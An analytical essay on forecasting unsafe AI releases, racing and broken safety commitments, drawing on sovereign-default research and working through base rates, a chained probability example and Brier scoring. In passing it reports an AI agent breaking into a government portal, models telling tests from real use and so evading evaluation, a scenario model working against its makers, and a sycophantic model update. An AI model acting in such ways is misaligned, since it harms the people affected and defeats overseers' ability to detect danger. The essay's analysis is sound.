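Insecurity doubles the risk of default in this example, but 95 per cent of insecure governments repaid, so a forecaster who predicted default for all of them would usually be wrong. Someone who studied only the 40 defaults might conclude that insecurity is the main cause, because three-quarters of those governments were insecure. They would not see that 60 per cent of all the governments were insecure.

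In 2002, Brazil had most of the warning signs of a political default. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, a left-wing candidate whose party had once called for a halt to foreign debt payments, led the presidential polls. The currency fell sharply, and the spread on Brazil's bonds passed 20 percentage points. But Lula promised during the campaign to honour the country's contracts, the IMF agreed to lend $30 billion, and he kept paying the debt after he won. If he had defaulted in 2003, the polls, the party's history and the pressure for social spending would have seemed to explain it convincingly.

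Statistical studies can have the same problem if they leave out countries that never defaulted, as one common method does. When Eberhardt left them out, the estimated effects of individual variables ranged from about a third to almost two and a half times their size in the full sample. The effects of the political measures were among those that changed substantially.

Politics can also look less important than it is, because lenders let governments they distrust borrow only a little. Eberhardt describes research by Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh, who argue that many autocracies stay out of the bond market because they know nobody would lend to them. If such governments seldom default on bonds, that does not show that lending them more would be safe.

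## Forecasting unsafe deployment, racing and broken commitments

Economists can fit a model of default to more than a hundred past crises, but frontier AI has produced only a handful of comparable decisions, so a forecaster has to work out each estimate individually. A sensible order is to write a question that events can settle, identify the person who will decide, list that person's payoffs and time horizon, ask what rivals will do, and find out who could block the decision. The last step is to choose a probability, starting from a base rate (how often such things have happened in comparable cases).

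### Writing a question that events can settle

Loose wording can make a forecast almost meaningless even when it comes true. Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on events, has a contract, *AIPAUSE*, that pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has "paused development or training on any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons. When Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model in November 2026, anyone who had bet on a pause could reasonably claim to have won.

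Someone on the other side of the bet could reply that the training hadn't started, and that *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described a delay, not a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A bet on whether AI companies will stop could therefore depend on a decision that may have slowed them by two or three days.

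A better question about pauses would state how long the pause must last and which work must stop. The table lists similarly specific questions about unsafe deployment, racing and broken commitments. Each question covers one developer, and a forecaster could adapt it for others.

| Outcome | Question | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deployment | During 2027, will OpenAI release a model that its own tests place above a danger threshold, without a safeguard that its Preparedness Framework required for that threshold on 1 January 2027? | OpenAI's safety report, an outside audit, or a finding by a court or regulator, published by 30 June 2028 |
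| Racing | During 2027, will Anthropic use a new frontier model for capabilities research within 14 days of finishing its training, or shorten or drop that waiting period? | Anthropic's announcements and its outside evaluators' findings, published by 30 June 2028 |
| Broken commitment | During 2027, will Google DeepMind loosen or remove a safeguard in its Frontier Safety Framework and, within 90 days, release a model that the old wording would have covered? | A comparison of the two versions by three reviewers chosen in advance, who decide by majority |

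The question about OpenAI specifies the framework as of a fixed date because the company could otherwise avoid a breach by rewriting the rule. It allows an extra six months for evidence to appear because companies do not always disclose problems promptly. For example, Australia's government took about three months to learn that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal.

Racing is the hardest outcome to turn into a forecasting question, because nobody can observe how fast a developer would go if its rivals had to keep the same pace. A forecaster can instead ask whether Anthropic will keep to its waiting period, because the company adopted it as a small step towards a speed limit. Outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic, so someone other than its executives might notice a breach. But Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment and might end it because it achieved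 nothing, so a forecaster should ask separately whether the company gives a competitor's progress as a reason for ending it.

### The decision-maker's payoffs and horizon

A forecast should name the person who can approve or block the decision. For a release, that is usually the chief executive, perhaps with the head of safety. A pause could come from the companies, California's government or the federal government. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, looks for ways to get a pause within six to 12 months and suggests persuading the companies or California. Jurkovic would turn to Congress or the Trump administration only after an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. Each of the three needs a separate forecast because they have different reasons to act.

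The forecaster then lists what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose, and when. The list includes revenue, the next funding round and the person's own job, as well as less obvious rewards such as easier hiring. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, caution helps Anthropic hire people, which partly offsets the revenue it loses by waiting.

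Decision-makers' beliefs also matter. Amodei thinks it is possible to build AI safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed this. New evidence of danger will therefore change Anthropic's course only if it persuades him or someone who can overrule him. Executives tend to describe their own motives generously, so what they have given up is better evidence of those motives than what they say. The forecaster also has to finish the list of motives and beliefs before the decision is made. Otherwise, the forecaster can explain either choice by saying the decision-maker had a short time horizon, as an analyst could with Argentina's default.

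### Rivals and vetoes

Fudenberg and Koh show that racing and pacing can both be stable at the same level of danger, so a forecaster also needs to know what the decision-maker expects rivals to do. They note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support after Amodei's September 2026 call for slower development. Voicing support is easy, but it may make each executive more willing to believe the others would slow down.

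Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, favours a pause in which one company stops first and resumes if nobody follows. He doubts that it is always easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do. Such a promise would require them to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions, which he says companies don't tend to do. If so, a forecaster should expect executives to respond more strongly to a rival's launch, which everyone can see, than to reports that a rival has slowed its research.

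The forecaster also has to identify the right rival. In *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, Abu Baker (2026) argues that American companies could slow down for a month without losing their lead over China. A reply to the post supports this with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, reached a score that an OpenAI model had first passed six months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used different scores and put the gap at about three months. By either measure, American companies would still be ahead of China after a month's delay. But Anthropic could still lose its position against OpenAI and Google, so an executive may have good reason to fear a delay that poses little risk to the country.

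A veto counts only if its holder would learn of the release in time and be willing to use it. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, which shows that the federal government can stop a developer when it wants to. But neither a board nor the government can block a release because of a danger that nobody has found. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

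### Choosing a base rate

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had safety frameworks for at least part of each year from 2024 to 2026, or roughly nine developer-years. Anthropic weakened some part of its policy in all three years, and OpenAI did so in 2025. That is at least four of the nine developer-years, or 44 per cent, which is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a developer will loosen its framework next year. The broken commitment described in the table should be less likely, because the developer must also release an affected model soon afterwards.

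Unsafe releases are rarer. When an event has happened k times in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession estimates its chance next time as

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule avoids treating something as impossible just because it has not happened yet. The closest case in these nine developer-years is GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released without safeguards that a watchdog said its framework required. Whether that release counts as unsafe depends on how one reads a disputed sentence in the framework. The estimate is 2/11, or 18 per cent, if it counts and 1/11, or 9 per cent, if it does not.

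Both estimates may be too low for 2027, because developers had fewer chances to release a model unsafely when few models were near a danger threshold. A forecaster can adjust for such differences by changing the odds. Suppose a developer urgently needs money, and the forecaster thinks this is twice as common in years with an unsafe release as in years without one. The 9 per cent estimate is equivalent to odds of 1 to 10, and doubling them gives 2 to 10, or 17 per cent. The doubling is a guess, and political information improved forecasts of sovereign default only slightly, so large adjustments need strong evidence.

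### A worked forecast

A forecaster can also estimate the chance of an unsafe release by breaking it into steps. Consider an imaginary developer, with figures that are purely illustrative. There is a 50 per cent chance that one of its models will cross its danger threshold within a year. If that happens, there is a 40 per cent chance that the chief executive's private balance of gains and losses will favour release without the required safeguards. If it does, there is a 60 per cent chance that no veto will stop the release. The chance of an unsafe release is

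0.50 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.12

Now suppose investors put the developer under more pressure by making the next funding round depend on a launch. If that raises the middle figure to 70 per cent, the forecast rises from 12 to 21 per cent.

A forecaster who assumed that nobody chooses an economically dominated risk would set the middle figure at or near zero whenever society would do better to wait, so the forecast would also be close to zero, however strong the pressure on the executive. After an unsafe release, this forecaster might also conclude that the developer must have had good evidence the model was safe. The opposite mistake is to assume that every executive who could gain from a release will want one, which sets the middle figure at 100 per cent and gives a forecast of 30 per cent.

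A forecaster can multiply the three figures only if each is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. Estimating each one separately may miss something that affects all of them, such as a close rival. In the next table, there is an even chance of a close rival, and the separate averages are still 50, 40 and 60 per cent.

| Step | Chance if a rival is close (per cent) | Chance if no rival is close (per cent) | Average (per cent) |
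|---|---|---|---|
| A model crosses the threshold | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| The private balance favours release | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| No veto stops it | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| All three happen | 33.6 | 2.4 | 18 |

The correct forecast is 18 per cent, not 12, because the conditions that favour each step tend to occur together. A model is more likely to cross the threshold when a rival is close, which is also when the executive most wants to release it and the board is least willing to object. Dependence between the steps can also lower the forecast. If staff and regulators watch most closely when an executive is eager to launch, the chance that no veto stops the release might fall from 60 to 40 per cent, which would lower the original forecast from 12 to 8 per cent.

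The chance of an unsafe release also depends on the number of developers. If three developers each had a 12 per cent chance of an unsafe release and acted independently, the chance of at least one such release would be 32 per cent. Because developers respond to each other, the true figure would probably be lower, but several unsafe releases in the same year would be more likely.

### Where the comparison with debt holds

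Economists can study hundreds of defaults, but no AI catastrophe has yet occurred, so they cannot estimate a rate from past cases. The effect sizes from debt research therefore do not carry over to AI. Qian and Roch's estimate of how much polarization adds to the number of defaults cannot be used to predict how often a divided board would release a dangerous model. The motives carry over better, since people in many fields take risks when others bear the losses. A forecaster of unsafe deployment also needs a record of decisions rather than disasters, and developers decide on releases every few months.

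Investors reprice government debt every day, which limits how much a distrusted government can borrow. Hatchondo and colleagues found that this limit could make political defaults rarer where politics was less stable. AI developers face no similar limit. Investors may fund a company they expect to break its safety rules if they also expect it to make money. A forecaster should therefore not assume that distrust will keep a reckless developer small.

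Countries survive default, and most eventually borrow again. A leader whose job is already at risk can gamble for resurrection because he would lose little else if the gamble failed. Executives of a struggling AI company have the same motive to risk an accident that would bankrupt the company but leave them unharmed. They have much less reason to risk a catastrophe that could kill them, unless they doubt the danger or think a rival would cause the disaster anyway.

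A careless AI developer can impose most of the harm from an accident on others, while a country that defaults bears much of the harm itself. Developers therefore have at least as strong an incentive to ignore other people's losses. Because the harm from an accident is shared, they also have a motive that models of debt usually leave out: they may go ahead because holding back would not prevent the disaster.

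Short horizons explain less about why leaders would risk a shared catastrophe than about why they risk default. A minister who leaves office escapes the blame for a later default, but a former executive would still suffer in a global disaster. The disaster may also come before the decision-maker leaves office. Jurkovic thinks superintelligence could arrive by early 2028 if nothing slows it down, and Donald Trump's term runs until January 2029. A president who believed that forecast would have little reason to expect the consequences to fall on a successor. Short horizons still matter for smaller accidents and for harms that develop slowly.

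Company executives, rather than governments, often make the decisions about AI. Theories about elections and alternating parties apply to governments that regulate AI, but only loosely to a chief executive whose job depends on a board, investors and staff. Limited liability gives a failing company's owners an incentive to gamble, similar to the one a finance minister can face. Unlike a country, a company is subject to a government that can block its decisions, so the worked forecast needs a separate figure for vetoes.

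### What existing forecasts say

Published forecasts of safety pauses used to be very low. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) asked whether any of these companies would announce a halt to all training runs above a certain size before 2026. The combined estimate of 85 people was 2.5 per cent at one point, and the forecast had fallen to 0.1 per cent by October 2025. A play-money market, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, stood at 12 per cent earlier that year. Since both used the same rules, the gap between 2.5 and 12 per cent must come from when the forecasts were made or who made them.

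Forecasts rose in 2026, although the questions also changed. Traders on Kalshi's broader contract put the chance of a pause before 2027 at 10 per cent in early June, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* They had traded only about $5,000 in total, so one modest bet might have moved the price. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* listed the same contract at 13 per cent that month.

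By 10 October, traders on another prediction market gave a 40 per cent chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, a month after the deadline. The traders may have been right that a slowdown was becoming more likely but wrong about when. Investors in Ecuador's bonds made a similar mistake when they expected Rafael Correa to default soon after taking office.

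Conditional forecasts look more useful to policymakers, but they are harder to check. On Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that at least three leading developers would jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026. A linked Metaculus forecast, made by 15 people, was that AGI would arrive in May 2030 if three developers did so and in April 2028 if they did not. The developers made no such commitment, so Metaculus cancelled the 2030 forecast, and its accuracy cannot be checked.

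Even a well-tested conditional forecast would not show that the commitment itself delayed AGI by two years. Developers might agree to limits because progress had already become difficult, and that difficulty would delay AGI anyway. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes how to study this problem with a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe what happens, which they cannot do with an AI company.

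The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a possible race in more detail and has two endings. In the race ending, a committee learns that the leading American company's newest model may be working against its makers but keeps using it, partly because a Chinese rival is only about two months behind. In the other ending, the committee slows down. The scenario helps a forecaster see how danger, rivalry and a failed veto could combine, but it doesn't give a probability for either ending.

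Some of the assumptions in *AI 2027* can already be checked. The scenario put the leading Chinese company about six months behind in mid-2026, close to the gap in the Epoch scores. AI research seems to be speeding up sooner than in the scenario. Jurkovic cites Ryan Greenblatt's calculation that the acceleration reported inside Anthropic in November 2026 does not occur in *AI 2027* until around March 2027. These comparisons support the scenario's account of the technology, but they don't test its assumptions about the committee.

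The group's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) also gives median estimates of how much Anthropic's recent measures would achieve, based on a model with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using each new model for capabilities research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
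| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates in both rows assume the waiting period continues throughout the takeoff. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The estimate of two to three days for the six-week pretraining delay comes from the same model, though Lifland thinks this figure slightly understates the effect. Someone who correctly forecast that Anthropic would delay training could therefore still greatly overestimate how much the delay would slow AI.

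Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that Anthropic would need six more generations of Claude once rapid self-improvement began. Six waits would total 84 days, several times Lifland's median estimates. Researchers can keep using older models during each wait, so adding up the waits probably overstates the delay.

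Proposals and borrowed figures are easy to mistake for forecasts. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, an outcome the group wants rather than expects. Gan's 75 per cent chance of catastrophe comes from the same group, as does his 40 per cent chance if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Averaging his figures with the group's would count the same judgement twice.

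### The case for simpler methods

Base rates alone may predict better than a detailed account of motives. In Hellwig's test on fiscal crises, a simple average of past crisis rates beat a standard model with ten inputs. Small errors also compound when a forecaster multiplies several guesses. The worked forecast gives 12 per cent, but the correct answer would be 6 per cent if each figure in it were 10 percentage points too high, and 21 per cent if each were 10 points too low.

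A chain of steps can also leave out other ways for an event to happen. A developer could release a dangerous model because it never ran the right test. OpenAI made this mistake with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, although that case was much less serious. If such oversights added 5 percentage points, the forecast would rise from 12 to 17 per cent. A forecast that starts from past unsafe releases already includes these cases, if they were discovered.

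Another simple method is to ask an AI system. Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Like human experts, they also keep underestimating AI progress. The failures Alexander lists include a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year.

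That mistake matters for safety because a model has to be capable before it can cross a danger threshold. If the chance of crossing is 70 per cent instead of 50, the worked forecast rises from 12 to 17 per cent, even though the executive's motives are the same. Base rates have the same weakness, since they come from years when models were less capable. The simplest forecast should be the default, but forecasters should move away from it when they have clear evidence that conditions have changed.

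### Keeping score

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 40 per cent forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalises confident mistakes much more heavily, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score.

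Suppose 18 per cent of comparable cases end in an unsafe release, as in the example with dependence. The table shows each method's average score if it gives the same forecast every time.

| Method | Forecast (per cent) | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume almost nobody chooses dominated risks | 1 | 0.177 | 0.84 |
| Base rate, with the disputed release not counted | 9 | 0.156 | 0.51 |
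| Steps, ignoring dependence | 12 | 0.151 | 0.49 |
| Steps, allowing for dependence | 18 | 0.148 | 0.47 |
| Assume every executive favours release | 30 | 0.162 | 0.51 |

The forecast of 18 per cent has a better expected Brier score than the forecast of 12 per cent because 18 per cent is the true probability in this example. It would take about 650 independent questions for the expected gap between their scores to reach twice its standard error. Distinguishing forecasts of 10 and 40 per cent to the same standard would take only about 43 questions if 40 per cent were correct. Questions about the same company in the same month aren't independent, so more would be needed in practice.

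Forecasters can learn faster by scoring their predictions of each step as well as the final outcome. They could record whether a model crossed its threshold, whether executives then sought to release it without the required safeguards, and whether anyone blocked them. Evidence on the last two would often have to come from leaks or published audits. A forecaster who is good at predicting capabilities but poor at predicting vetoes would then know which estimate to improve.

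A fair comparison also requires forecasts from every method on the same questions and on the same day, before anyone knows the results. The questions should cover developers under little pressure as well as those in trouble. If they covered only companies already close to an unsafe release, a method that always predicted the worst would look more accurate than it is.
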